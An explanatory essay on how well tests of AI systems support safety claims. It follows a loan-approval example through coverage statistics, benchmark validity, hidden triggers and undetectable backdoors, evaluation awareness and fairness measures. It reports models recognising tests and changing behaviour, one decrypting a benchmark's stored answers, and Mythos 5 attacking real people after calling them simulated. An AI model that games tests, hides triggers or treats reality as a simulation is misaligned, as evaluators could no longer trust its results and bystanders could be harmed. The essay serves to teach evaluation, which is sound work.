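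### Scenarios within a declared domain

Makers of self-driving cars limit the problem by declaring an operational design domain, the conditions in which the car is meant to drive itself. One car's domain might be motorways in daylight without snow. Testers divide the domain into scenarios, such as another car cutting in, and vary the speeds, distances and weather within each. They then report how many of the scenarios and combinations they have tested.

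Measuring which situations the tests cover is more informative than counting miles, because a car can drive a long way without meeting anything unusual. NIST gives the example of a fatal crash that involved four factors at once: a truck's white colour, its height, its angle and a brightly lit sky. A test plan would have included that combination only if someone had thought to list the colour of trucks and the brightness of the sky.

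Testing combinations of factors can work well when the relevant factors are on the list. NIST quotes a 2023 study of automated driving functions by Klück and colleagues, in which testing three-factor combinations found every type of fault under study. Random testing and automated searches for failures did not always find them all. But *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018) warns that a fault may depend on a combination of more factors than a covering array tests, and treats these arrays as a supplement to methods such as random testing.

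The lender could declare a domain too. It might use the system only for personal loan applications below a certain amount, with documents in English and no more than 30 pages, and send everything else to a loan officer. It would then have fewer situations to test, but would also have to test whether the system recognises applications outside the domain. Even inside the domain, two applications that match on every listed factor can contain completely different text.

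### Estimating what the tests have not shown

Testing every situation on a list can't show whether the list is missing any. Good–Turing estimation, which Alan Turing developed and I. J. Good published in 1953, uses statistics to estimate how much remains unseen. *STADS* (2018) applies it to software testing by treating discoveries in a program like species in a forest. If many species have turned up only once, there are probably more to find.

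Let n be the number of tests and s the number of failure types that have appeared exactly once. Then:

chance that the next case shows a new type of failure ≈ s/n

Suppose the lender's 3,000 tests had instead produced 13 failures. The system misread a pension in ten of them, and the other three were each of a different type. Three types have appeared once, so the estimate is 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000. In a million applications, about 1,000 would show a type of failure that the tests never revealed. The ten pension failures don't enter the estimate because the lender already knows about that type.

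This works because each test can be treated as if it came after the other 2,999. Only three of the 3,000 tests would then have revealed a new type of failure. If the next application comes from the same mix, it has about the same chance, one in 1,000, of revealing one.

*An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) proposes using s/n to decide when to release software. This estimate is conservative only on average, although the paper describes it as a conservative upper bound. In the paper's simulation of 20 equally common defects, the estimate from 25 observations was at or above the true value in only 53% of runs. The method also requires the observations to be real encounters by users, and the lender's tests meet that condition only if they follow the operational profile.

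Nothing failed in the lender's actual tests, so s and the estimate are both zero. This does not prove that no failures remain. A type of failure that affects one application in 10,000 would probably not have appeared in the tests, leaving the estimate at zero. With the same 3,000 passes, the 3/n bound allows a failure rate of up to 1 in 1,000. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas acknowledge a proof that no method can reliably estimate the unseen part without assumptions about how common the rare types are.

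The estimate also depends on how the lender sorts its failures. If it groups the three failures that each appeared once as "misread income", it has one type that appeared three times, and the estimate drops from 1 in 1,000 to zero, although the system hasn't changed.

After a clean result, the lender can learn more by counting kinds of application. If 60 of the 3,000 test files were the only ones of their kind, about 2% of future applications, or 20,000 a year, will be of a kind the tests didn't include. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) uses the same idea when testing has found no errors, taking the estimated chance of discovering something new as an upper bound on the chance that the next input exposes an error.

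### What benchmarks measure

Before building anything, the lender will probably compare models by their scores on benchmarks, which are shared sets of test questions with a fixed scoring method. A benchmark has construct validity if its scores are good evidence about the quality it is supposed to measure, such as reasoning or fairness.

For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading research conferences. Only 53.4% of the articles presenting them offered evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. The review didn't include benchmarks that companies released outside these conferences.

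Many benchmarks also reuse convenient material, which can distort the sample. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam taken without a calculator. The exam uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score doesn't predict how it will handle larger ones. A loan benchmark built from tidy textbook cases would have the same weakness.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. If two benchmarks measure the same quality, they should rank models in a similar order. Rankings from safety benchmarks with the same label often agreed only weakly. Desai and colleagues caution that a label such as "bias" may cover several different things, so weak agreement doesn't prove that a benchmark is badly made.

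Researchers found that the accuracy score on BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark, can't separate stereotyping from bad reasoning. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The right answer is that the text doesn't say. A model might choose John because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly. Model rankings on BBQ agreed more closely with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with rankings on other bias benchmarks. BBQ is often the only bias result that companies report for a new model, so a lender could easily mistake a good reasoning score for evidence of fairness.

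Scores can also be too high because the questions, or close copies of them, were in the model's training data, which researchers call contamination. GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, is one likely case, because Bean and colleagues report that models did significantly worse on new questions of the same kind. Contamination can happen by accident, since developers train models on huge amounts of text from the internet. Developers can also overfit to a popular benchmark without training on its questions, by keeping whichever methods raise the score.

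The lender runs the same risk with its own tests. If its supplier trained the model on last year's loan decisions, and the 3,000 test files came from the same archive, the training data may have included the test answers. Repairing the system and rerunning the same files until they all pass also weakens the evidence. The lender should keep some files away from everyone who works on the system and use them only for the final test.

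### The gap between evaluation and use

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between how systems perform in tests before release and how they perform in use. The report, which covers evidence published before December 2025, attributes the gap to benchmarks that don't measure what they claim to, test scores that don't predict behaviour in use, and failures that nobody anticipated. It also says that most developers don't track or disclose contamination, which occurs when test material appears in training data.

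In one study, researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The warmer models were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely than the originals to make errors such as confirming false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the originals. In another study of more than 300,000 real interactions in a medical setting, models with strong benchmark scores still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers.

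More realistic tests would narrow the gap, but they take time and computing power. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some outside evaluators had only days to examine a new model before release, instead of the weeks they once had. Evaluators often shared a single connection to the model with other testers, and a usage cap kept them from running large tests. Computing costs were also rising. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, said these limits arose because companies grant access voluntarily, so evaluators "have to stay on their good side".

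Such limits weaken what an evaluator can conclude. Suppose an evaluator has three days and can send the loan system 1,000 messages a day. That allows 3,000 one-message tests, and if they all pass, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1 in 1,000. If each test is instead a realistic ten-message conversation, the evaluator can run only 300, and the bound rises to 1 in 100 even if they all pass.

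## Behaviour that appears only outside the tests

Longer and more realistic tests still mislead if something in live use changes how the system behaves. A trigger is a feature of the input or setting that switches on behaviour otherwise absent, and it can be innocent. For example, the loan system might ignore the debt ceiling whenever an application arrives through the lender's new mobile app. If a fifth of real applicants use the app but almost none of the archived files came through it, the system could pass all 3,000 tests and still get many real applications wrong.

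### Triggers that random tests miss

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how wrong a tester can be in this position if the tester sees only inputs and outputs. The trigger is present with probability ε in a random test and with a larger probability δ in real use. L is the extra loss that the trigger causes, on a scale from 0 to 1. If every application with the trigger fails and no other does, L is 1. Without the trigger, the system's outputs are identical to those of a safe system. The tester runs m random tests and estimates the average loss in use. In the worst case, the expected error of any such estimate is at least

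(δL/4) × (1 − ε)^m

Suppose the trigger appears in one test file in 100,000, so ε is 0.00001, and in a fifth of real applications, so δ is 0.2. With L = 1, the first factor is 0.05. The second is the chance that none of the 3,000 test files contains the trigger, which is 0.99999^3,000, or about 97%. Their product is 0.0485, so the lender's estimate of the failure rate could be off by an average of at least 4.85 percentage points, or about 48,500 applications a year. The 3/n bound gave a maximum of 1,000 failures a year, but it holds only if the tests match real use.

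The proof compares two systems. One is safe, and the other fails whenever the trigger is present, which would mean 200,000 failures a year. With 97% probability, the tests don't show which system the lender has, so the lender must make the same estimate for both. If it estimates a failure rate of zero, it is right about the safe system and 20 percentage points too low for the other. If it estimates 10%, it is off by 10 points for both. The formula's lower bound on the error is only about half that size because its proof is looser than necessary.

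The lender would need about 3/ε random tests, or 300,000, to have a 95% chance of encountering the trigger at least once. If it drew its tests from live applications instead, a fifth of them would contain the trigger, and 14 tests would be enough.

Testers don't have to choose inputs at random, however. For those who pick each input in the light of earlier answers, Srivastava proves a weaker bound:

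(εL/4) × (1 − mε)

With the same numbers, this comes to about 0.0000024, or 2.4 failures in a million applications. The bound is so low because the proof scatters the trigger at random over all possible inputs. Any input the tester picks then has the same small chance of containing the trigger. On average, a real application has that same chance, so the trigger does little harm. The proof therefore doesn't show that a thoughtful tester would miss a trigger that is common in use, since someone at the lender might think of trying the mobile app.

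Srivastava needs a further assumption from cryptography to show that a trigger can be both common in use and hidden from clever testers. Someone in the live setting must hold a secret that makes it easy to produce inputs with the trigger, and producing them without the secret must be practically impossible. Every real input could then contain the trigger, and no efficient tester limited to inputs and outputs could do noticeably better than guessing.

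White-box access helps if the tester has a probe, a program that reads the model's internal activity and guesses whether the trigger is present. The probe must do better than chance: the share of triggered inputs that it flags, plus the share of other inputs that it clears, must exceed 1. The tester also needs a sample of inputs from real use. If a probe is right 90% of the time in both groups and flags 26% of live applications, the share p with the trigger follows from

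0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.26

which gives p = 0.2. The lender would know that a fifth of live applications switch on something its tests almost never did, even before anyone had noticed a failure.

Srivastava also gives a formula for the number of samples needed to estimate the loss, but it is unreliable because its correction for the probe's mistakes works only in special cases. In this example, it would put the loss on triggered applications at 78% when the true figure is 100%. The larger practical difficulty is building a probe for a trigger nobody has seen and knowing how accurate the probe is. Srivastava notes that the proofs concern models constructed to be as hard to test as possible, and don't imply that ordinary training produces such models.

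### Backdoors that a dishonest maker plants

A backdoor is a trigger that someone deliberately builds into a model and can use at will. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) give the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key that lets it change any application very slightly so that the model approves it. It could sell this service to applicants. The bank's accuracy tests would not detect the backdoor, because ordinary applications almost never contain such a change.

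Goldwasser and colleagues define two levels of undetectability for backdoors. A backdoor is black-box undetectable if someone who lacks its key and can only run the model can't feasibly find even one input on which the model's output differs from the original's. It is white-box undetectable if inspectors who have the model's parameters and training data still can't feasibly tell the model from an honestly trained one.

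Their black-box construction works on any classifier. The backdoor activates only for an input that carries a valid digital signature, which lets a computer check that a message came from the holder of a secret key. The construction assumes that nobody without the key can forge a signature, and a tester who found such an input would in effect have forged one.

The white-box constructions cover far fewer models. One applies to random Fourier features, a much simpler learning method than those behind language models, and assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard. The other applies to random networks with a single hidden layer and assumes that sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint pattern involving only a few variables in noisy data, is hard. In both, the maker runs the standard training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only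 with the random numbers it uses. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the same is possible with other popular training methods.

These proofs all concern a maker who intends to cheat. They show that a backdoor could exist, but give no reason to expect one in a model trained honestly. The lender has to decide how far to trust its supplier, and more tests of the finished model can't settle that.

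Evidence about how the supplier trained the model could help more. The supplier might prove that it ran an agreed training program using random numbers that the lender provided. This works if the supplier only rents out computing power, but is much harder to arrange if the lender also relies on the supplier's expertise in designing the training. The lender could instead train the model a little further to try to remove any backdoor, but Goldwasser and colleagues show that signature-based backdoors can survive this. Adding random noise to each input can disable a backdoor if the lender knows roughly how large the hidden changes are.

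### The argument that safety is undecidable

A more sweeping argument is that nobody can verify any AI system, because safety is undecidable. This means that no algorithm can correctly determine in every case whether a system is safe. The argument rests on Rice's theorem of 1953, which applies to properties of what a program computes, not of how its code is written. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it has such a property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

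A loan system can illustrate the proof. Suppose a checker could determine, for every program, whether it will ever break the credit policy. For any program P, we could build a loan system that runs P first and approves everyone if P finishes. This system breaks the policy exactly when P finishes, so checking it would show whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program, so the checker can't exist.

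In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) apply the theorem to AI and conclude that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary model always meets a given standard. They stress the word "arbitrary", since the theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but the answer for a particular program can be obvious. For example, a program that sends every file to a loan officer never approves anyone against the policy.

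A language model with fixed parameters is a particular program, and it always finishes if the developer limits the length of its inputs and outputs, because it does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each piece of text it produces. As Melo and colleagues point out, an input of L bits has only 2^L possible values, so a tester could in principle check them all. If the model makes random choices, the tester can treat the random numbers as part of the input.

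As with Dijkstra's multiplying circuit, there are far too many inputs for the lender to do this in practice. But the obstacle is the amount of computation, and a proof that covers many inputs at once can sometimes get around it. The question becomes undecidable again if the developer puts the model in a loop and lets it act until it judges that it has finished. Melo and colleagues note that a fixed limit on the number of steps makes the question decidable.

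Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, makes a stronger claim about future systems with general abilities: no algorithm can certify their safety without error, without gaps and with a feasible amount of computation. The paper grants that exhaustive search can in principle determine whether any one fixed, finite system is safe, but objects that checking can take impossibly long in the worst case. It applies the term "undecidable" to a certificate that holds for every possible finite configuration, or one that predicts whether a system that rewrites itself will still be safe afterwards.

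The lender needs a verdict on one model with fixed parameters, and it can demand a new check whenever the supplier changes the model. Undecidability therefore adds no obstacle beyond cost. It would matter much more if the lender bought a system that rewrote its own code between applications.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

The absence of a test can itself be the trigger. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected the standard laboratory emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The software ran the pollution controls fully during the test and reduced them on the road. Regulators could have repeated the laboratory test thousands of times without finding anything wrong.

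Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by driving diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment on board. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, had hired them to do the study. In 2014 they reported that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, and another 5 to 20 times. Both models had passed in the laboratory. California's regulator then ran its own tests, and in September 2015 Volkswagen admitted installing the software, which was in about 11 million cars worldwide.

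Volkswagen's engineers wrote that switch deliberately. Training could give a language model a tendency to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it, and that tendency would not appear in any line of code.

### What measurements of evaluation awareness show

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. A model may be able to recognise a test when a researcher asks, yet never mention it unprompted. It may also say that it suspects a test, either in its answer or in the reasoning it writes first, and then behave as it would have otherwise. Evaluation awareness makes a test result misleading only if it changes the model's behaviour. Researchers therefore need to measure recognition, unprompted mentions and changes in behaviour separately.

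In 2025, Needham and colleagues measured how well models can tell tests from real use. For *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, they collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from both and asked models to judge which were which. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 92% for the human judges.

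The ability has since spread. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported in June that, according to a laboratory called Neo Research, Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months. The models that could detect tests included Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro, according to Constantin (2026) in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*.

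*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested whether four models would sabotage safety research when given the role of research assistant in a simulated AI company. It also analysed the models' ability to distinguish such a scenario from real use, separately from their tendency to raise the distinction.

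Testers can count how often a model mentions that it might be in a test, but to interpret the count they also need the rate in ordinary use. A model that raised the possibility in every conversation, including real ones, would score 100% in tests even if it could not tell tests from real use. The count also depends on the reasoning text that a model writes, which monitors commonly review along with its actions. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening.

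A model can also register that it is being tested without writing anything about it. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the forum writer cheema (2026) examines Anthropic's attempt to measure this. An investigator reviews each audit transcript using tools for reading the model's internals, and a judge then scores the evidence of test awareness from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internals connect this awareness to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 scored that high on 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

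The 43% figure comes from the model's internals, not its written output, and comes closer to showing changed behaviour than a count of stated suspicions would. But as cheema objects, Anthropic gives little or no indication of which way the choices changed, or by how much. A model that refuses a harmful request because it suspects a test and one that complies because it assumes nothing is real could both score 6 or more.

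### How behaviour changes in a test

Experiments that directly compare behaviour in tests and in real use have found differences in both directions. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied six models at OpenAI working as agents on long tasks. They compared how the agents responded to a warning, a restriction or an obstacle in safety tests with how they handled similar decisions in real use. All six models behaved less safely in the tests, whereas Volkswagen's cars polluted less in tests than on the road.

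Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference to the results, but telling it what the evaluation was meant to measure made a large difference. Correct and incorrect descriptions shifted the results in opposite directions. The models that most often misstated the test's purpose also had the largest gap between tests and real use. A loan model that mistook the lender's tests for a fraud exercise, for example, might refuse applicants whom it would normally approve.

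*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 behaved better when told it was being tested, which is the more worrying direction for a change. The task was designed to tempt a model into taking a forbidden shortcut. In some runs, the prompt began with an extra line stating that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour. This line cut the share of runs with a shortcut from 34% to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the share fell only from 57% to 53%.

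The same model had almost never cheated on most of the other tempting tasks in peralice's collection, but it exploited weaknesses in the scoring of an ordinary programming task. It may therefore have cheated so rarely on the artificial tasks because it easily recognised them as tests. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

These results mean that a lender can't correct for evaluation awareness with a standard allowance. It would have to know the direction of the effect for its own model and tests.

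Recognising a test can also inflate a model's ability score. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that, in some cases, the model recognised which benchmark it was facing and decrypted the stored answers. The benchmark tests the ability to find obscure information on the web, and a correct answer obtained by decryption does not show that the model can search well.

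The opposite mistake, taking reality for a test, can hurt people. During a cybersecurity evaluation at AISI in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations that recreated the situation. In them, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models produced similar results.

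Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of a failure, even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. The lender should likewise record a failure if the loan system approves an obviously forged file and the stated reason is that the file must be a test. The system could approve a real forgery for the same reason.

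### Realistic tests and examination of internals

The usual remedy is to make tests more realistic, most directly by building them from real use. The lender could run recent applications through the complete system, in their original format and with the same tools and records available. If a trigger is in those applications, it will appear about as often in the tests as in live use.

To find out whether this has worked, the lender needs a comparison like Hsu and Arnesen's. OpenAI has begun to track the gap between tests and real use directly. In its results so far, even tests chosen to resemble real decisions gave lower success rates for every model, which is why the comparison is necessary. If the gap shrank after a change to the tests, that would be evidence that the change had helped.

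More realistic tests would not catch every harmful model. In *Plan B for Alignment*, Brazilek and Ornament (2026) consider a model with harmful aims that acts on them only when it is sure it isn't being tested. Such a model would pass even a perfectly realistic test. They propose making live use look more like a test, so that the model never becomes sure. They offer this idea for discussion and report no measurements of its effect.

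Examining a model's internals can reveal awareness of being tested that its text doesn't mention, as in Anthropic's audits. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, expects more capable models to be better at concealing what they have noticed. That would make examining internals more important, and a low rate of stated suspicion would be weak reassurance. But detecting awareness doesn't remove it, and the tools for reading internals can miss things. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. It also concedes that there may be harmful behaviour tied to particular contexts that is harder to find than expected. These doubts apply to any safety argument that relies on a model's performance in tests, as Google DeepMind's published safety case does.

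For a test closer to Volkswagen's road tests, the lender can run the system silently on live applications for a few weeks before relying on it, while loan officers continue to make every decision. Officers would then check a random sample of the system's recommendations against the credit policy. If the system passed all 3,000 earlier tests but fails on 30 of 3,000 live files, something differs between the two settings, and the lender can look for the difference before the system affects any applicant. The trial can't show what happens once the lender acts on the recommendations, when applicants may start to tailor their explanations to the system.

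## Testing for bias

Loan officers who check recommendations one at a time against the credit policy will not see bias, even on live files. The lender has to decide what should be equal across groups of applicants and then compare the groups.

### Three measures of equal treatment

Suppose the system gives each borderline applicant a risk score, an estimate of the chance of default, and recommends refusal when the score is above a cut-off. The lender could then require any of the following:

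- Equal approval rates: the system approves the same share of each group. Researchers call this statistical parity.
- Equal error rates: of the people who would repay, the system refuses the same share in each group, and of the people who would default, it approves the same share in each group.
- Equal meaning of a score: people with the same score default equally often, whichever group they belong to. This is calibration. A related measure, predictive parity, requires that the same share of refused applicants would have defaulted in each group. A calibrated score can still fail this, if one group's refused applicants have higher scores on average than the other's.

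An error here is a wrong prediction about repayment. It doesn't count as a failure in the lender's tests, because the policy allows either answer on these files.

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) formally defines these measures for tools that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The table below applies them to 1,000 borderline loan applicants from each of two groups. To keep the arithmetic simple, it uses default rates far higher than a real lender would accept.

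| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 500 | 200 |
| Would repay | 500 | 800 |
| Would default, and the system refuses | 400 | 160 |
| Would repay, but the system refuses | 100 | 40 |
| Approval rate | 50% | 80% |
| Share of refused applicants who would default | 80% | 80% |
| Share of would-be defaulters whom the system approves | 20% | 20% |
| Share of would-be repayers whom the system refuses | 20% | 5% |

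In each group, 80% of refused applicants would have defaulted, so a refusal is equally reliable in both. The system also approves the same share of defaulters in each group. But applicants who would have repaid are four times as likely to be refused in group A as in group B.

### Why the measures conflict

Better training would not necessarily remove this difference, because the quantities in the table depend on each other. Four symbols describe them for any one group:

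- p, the base rate, is the share of the group that would default.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of refused applicants who would default.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of would-be defaulters whom the system approves.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of would-be repayers whom the system refuses.

Correct refusals make up p × (1 − FNR) of the group, and wrong refusals make up (1 − p) × FPR. By the definition of PPV, the ratio of wrong refusals to correct ones is (1 − PPV)/PPV. Therefore

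(1 − p) × FPR = p × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV

and dividing by 1 − p gives Chouldechova's identity:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

With a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2, the last two factors are 0.25 and 0.8 in both groups, and their product is 0.2. The first factor is 0.5/0.5, or 1, in group A and 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, in group B. The false positive rate is therefore 20% in group A and 5% in group B.

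The lender could equalise the error rates by refusing more people in group B. If it refused 20% of the group's would-be repayers, it would turn away 160 of them, along with the 160 would-be defaulters it already refuses. Only half of the refusals in group B would then be correct, compared with 80% in group A.

Equal approval rates cause a different problem: they can force errors even if the system predicts repayment perfectly. Suppose the lender approved 650 people in each group. Only 500 people in group A would repay, so at least 150 of those approved would default. In group B, 800 people would repay, so the lender would have to refuse at least 150 of them.

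The same conflict lay behind a public dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool rated Black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, its maker, replied that a high-risk rating predicted reoffending equally well for both groups. Chouldechova examined 6,150 defendants in the same data and found support for both claims. 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants had reoffended. Even if high-risk ratings were correct equally often for both groups, and the tool missed the same share of reoffenders in each, those base rates would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The actual ratio was larger because the tool also missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders.

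Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores. In the lender's terms, it concerns three conditions: calibration within each group, the same average score for would-be defaulters in both groups, and the same average score for would-be repayers in both. A scoring method can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect, and it can come close to meeting all three only if one of these exceptions nearly holds. The theorem applies however the scores are produced, so replacing the system with loan officers would not avoid the trade-off.

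Neither exception helps the lender much. Perfect prediction is unattainable, and would still give approval rates of 50% and 80% in the example. If the base rates were equal, a system that gave everyone the same score would satisfy all three conditions without distinguishing between applicants. Chouldechova's identity allows another exception, because it covers only how often refused applicants would have defaulted. If all of them would have, the false positive rate is zero in both groups, whatever their base rates. But unless the system also refuses every applicant who would default, approved applicants would still be more likely to default in the group with the higher base rate.

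### Choosing a measure by context

"Free of bias" can therefore mean only that the gap between groups on a named measure is below a stated size. Chouldechova stresses that fairness is a social and ethical concept, so the choice of measure depends on the decision and on whom its errors hurt. She considers equal selection rates well suited to employment or admissions, where law or policy may call for them, but hard to justify when predicting reoffending.

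The lender's choice of fairness measure depends on how it uses the system. If loan officers set interest rates from the risk score, calibration matters, because they would otherwise overcharge one group. Kleinberg and colleagues add that if the same score means different things in two groups, whoever uses it has an incentive to treat the groups differently. If the main concern is that reliable people can't get credit, the lender should compare false positive rates. Comparing approval rates becomes more attractive if the lender distrusts its repayment records. For example, if it used to charge one group higher interest, and this pushed more of that group into default, the records would make the group look riskier than it would be on equal terms.

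Some of these are also harder to measure than others. The lender can calculate approval rates from the recommendations alone. To calculate false positive rates, it needs to know which refused applicants would have repaid, which past records can't show because those people never got a loan. It could find out by approving a random sample of applicants it would otherwise refuse, but it would lose money on those who defaulted. An auditor with a small budget will tend to measure approval rates, whether or not they suit the decision.

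If the choice of bias measure is left open, a supplier could calculate all the available measures and publish whichever looks best. The law may not prevent this, since the EU AI Act's rules on data and bias don't specify a single measure. The lender can guard against this by fixing the measure, the groups and the tolerated gap before testing, and by asking for the results for the other measures as well.

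### Why "no significant difference" does not show equality

Testers often report that a system is fair because they found no statistically significant difference between groups on their chosen measure, but this result does not rule out a real gap. A significance test calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed if there were no real gap. Testers call the gap significant if that figure is below 5%. When the figure is higher, there may be no real gap, or they may have tested too few cases to detect it.

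If a system approves 60% of one group's borderline applicants and 45% of another's, a lender that tests 50 files from each group has about a two-in-three chance of finding no significant difference. A smaller test is even more likely to miss the gap, so a supplier could improve its chances of a clean report by testing fewer files.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The lender sets a margin, say 5 points, and assumes that the real gap is at least that large unless the data make this implausible. In the usual version, the lender calculates a 90% confidence interval for the gap, a range of values compatible with the results. The system passes only if the whole interval lies between −5 and +5 points. A system whose real gap is 5 points or more has at most a 5% chance of passing.

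Suppose the lender observes approval rates of 50% and 49%. With 200 files per group, the interval for the difference runs from about −7 to +9 points, so the system doesn't pass. With 2,000 files per group, it runs from about −1.6 to +3.6 points, and the system passes. A significance test would show no significant difference in either case.

No sample can show that the gap is exactly zero, so the lender has to choose a margin above zero and justify it. If a group submits 100,000 borderline applications each year, a 5-percentage-point margin could allow 5,000 additional refusals a year.

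### How many cases each group needs

Detecting a small gap takes many more cases than the lender has tested. For approval rates near 50%, a significance test has an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point gap if the number of cases in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.02² ≈ 9,800

or about 10,000. The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold for significance and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The factor of 2 appears because both groups' approval rates are uncertain. Halving the gap would quadruple the number of cases.

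An equivalence test with a 2-point margin needs about 10,700 cases per group for an 80% chance of passing a system with no gap. If the system has a real gap of 1 point, which is within the margin, the test needs about 31,000 cases per group for the same chance.

If all of the lender's 3,000 test files were borderline and came equally from two groups, the smallest gap the lender could reliably detect would be about 5 percentage points. If one group supplied only a tenth of the files, that minimum would rise to 8.5 points. In practice only some of the files are borderline, so a gap would have to be even larger for the lender to detect it reliably.

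Comparing groups by one trait at a time can also miss bias against people with a particular combination of traits. For example, the system might approve 60% of young women and older men, but only 40% of older women and young men. If the four subgroups are equally large, the approval rate is 50% for women, men, the young and the old. Separate comparisons by sex and by age would show no difference.

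Two sexes, five ethnic groups and four age bands make 40 subgroups. At 10,000 cases each, the lender needs 400,000 cases to detect a 2-point gap between any two subgroups, or about half as many if it compares each subgroup with everyone else. If it spread its 3,000 files evenly, each subgroup would have 75, and the lender could reliably detect only gaps of about 23 points or more between two subgroups.

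Many comparisons also produce mistakes by chance. If the system treated all 40 subgroups equally, 40 significance tests would still raise about two false alarms on average. Equivalence tests can fail to confirm equal treatment where it exists. If each subgroup in a system with no gaps has an 80% chance of passing and the results are independent, the chance that all 40 pass is about 1 in 7,500. The lender would need much larger samples to support a claim about every subgroup.

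A lender may not have enough applications from a small subgroup to test for bias. If it receives a million applications a year and one in 1,000 comes from the subgroup, collecting a sample of 10,000 takes ten years, and the applicants may change in that time.

### Paired tests and covert bias

Paired tests need far fewer cases than tests that compare separate files. The lender takes a file, changes only a cue to the applicant's group, such as a name, and compares the two recommendations. If the change turns approval into refusal in 3% of pairs and refusal into approval in 1%, the net effect is 2 percentage points. About 800 pairs give an 80% chance of detecting it, whereas a test with separate files would need nearly 20,000.

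Changing only the names in a test shows only whether the system reacts to names. If the system refuses one group more often because its members tend to have short credit histories, the test won't reveal it. A system that ignores names may still react to how people write.

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues found this pattern in language models in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024). They adapted the matched-guise test from sociolinguistics, in which people hear a passage in two accents and judge the speakers. The models read texts in either African American English, a dialect many Black Americans speak, or Standard American English, and described the kind of person who would write them. In some comparisons, the two texts had the same meaning.

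The models associated the African American English texts with more negative traits, such as laziness. But when the prompt mentioned race explicitly, they expressed comparatively positive stereotypes about African Americans. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) notes that this contrast was especially strong in models trained with human feedback, such as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A tester who asked only about named racial groups would have passed models that were biased against the dialect.

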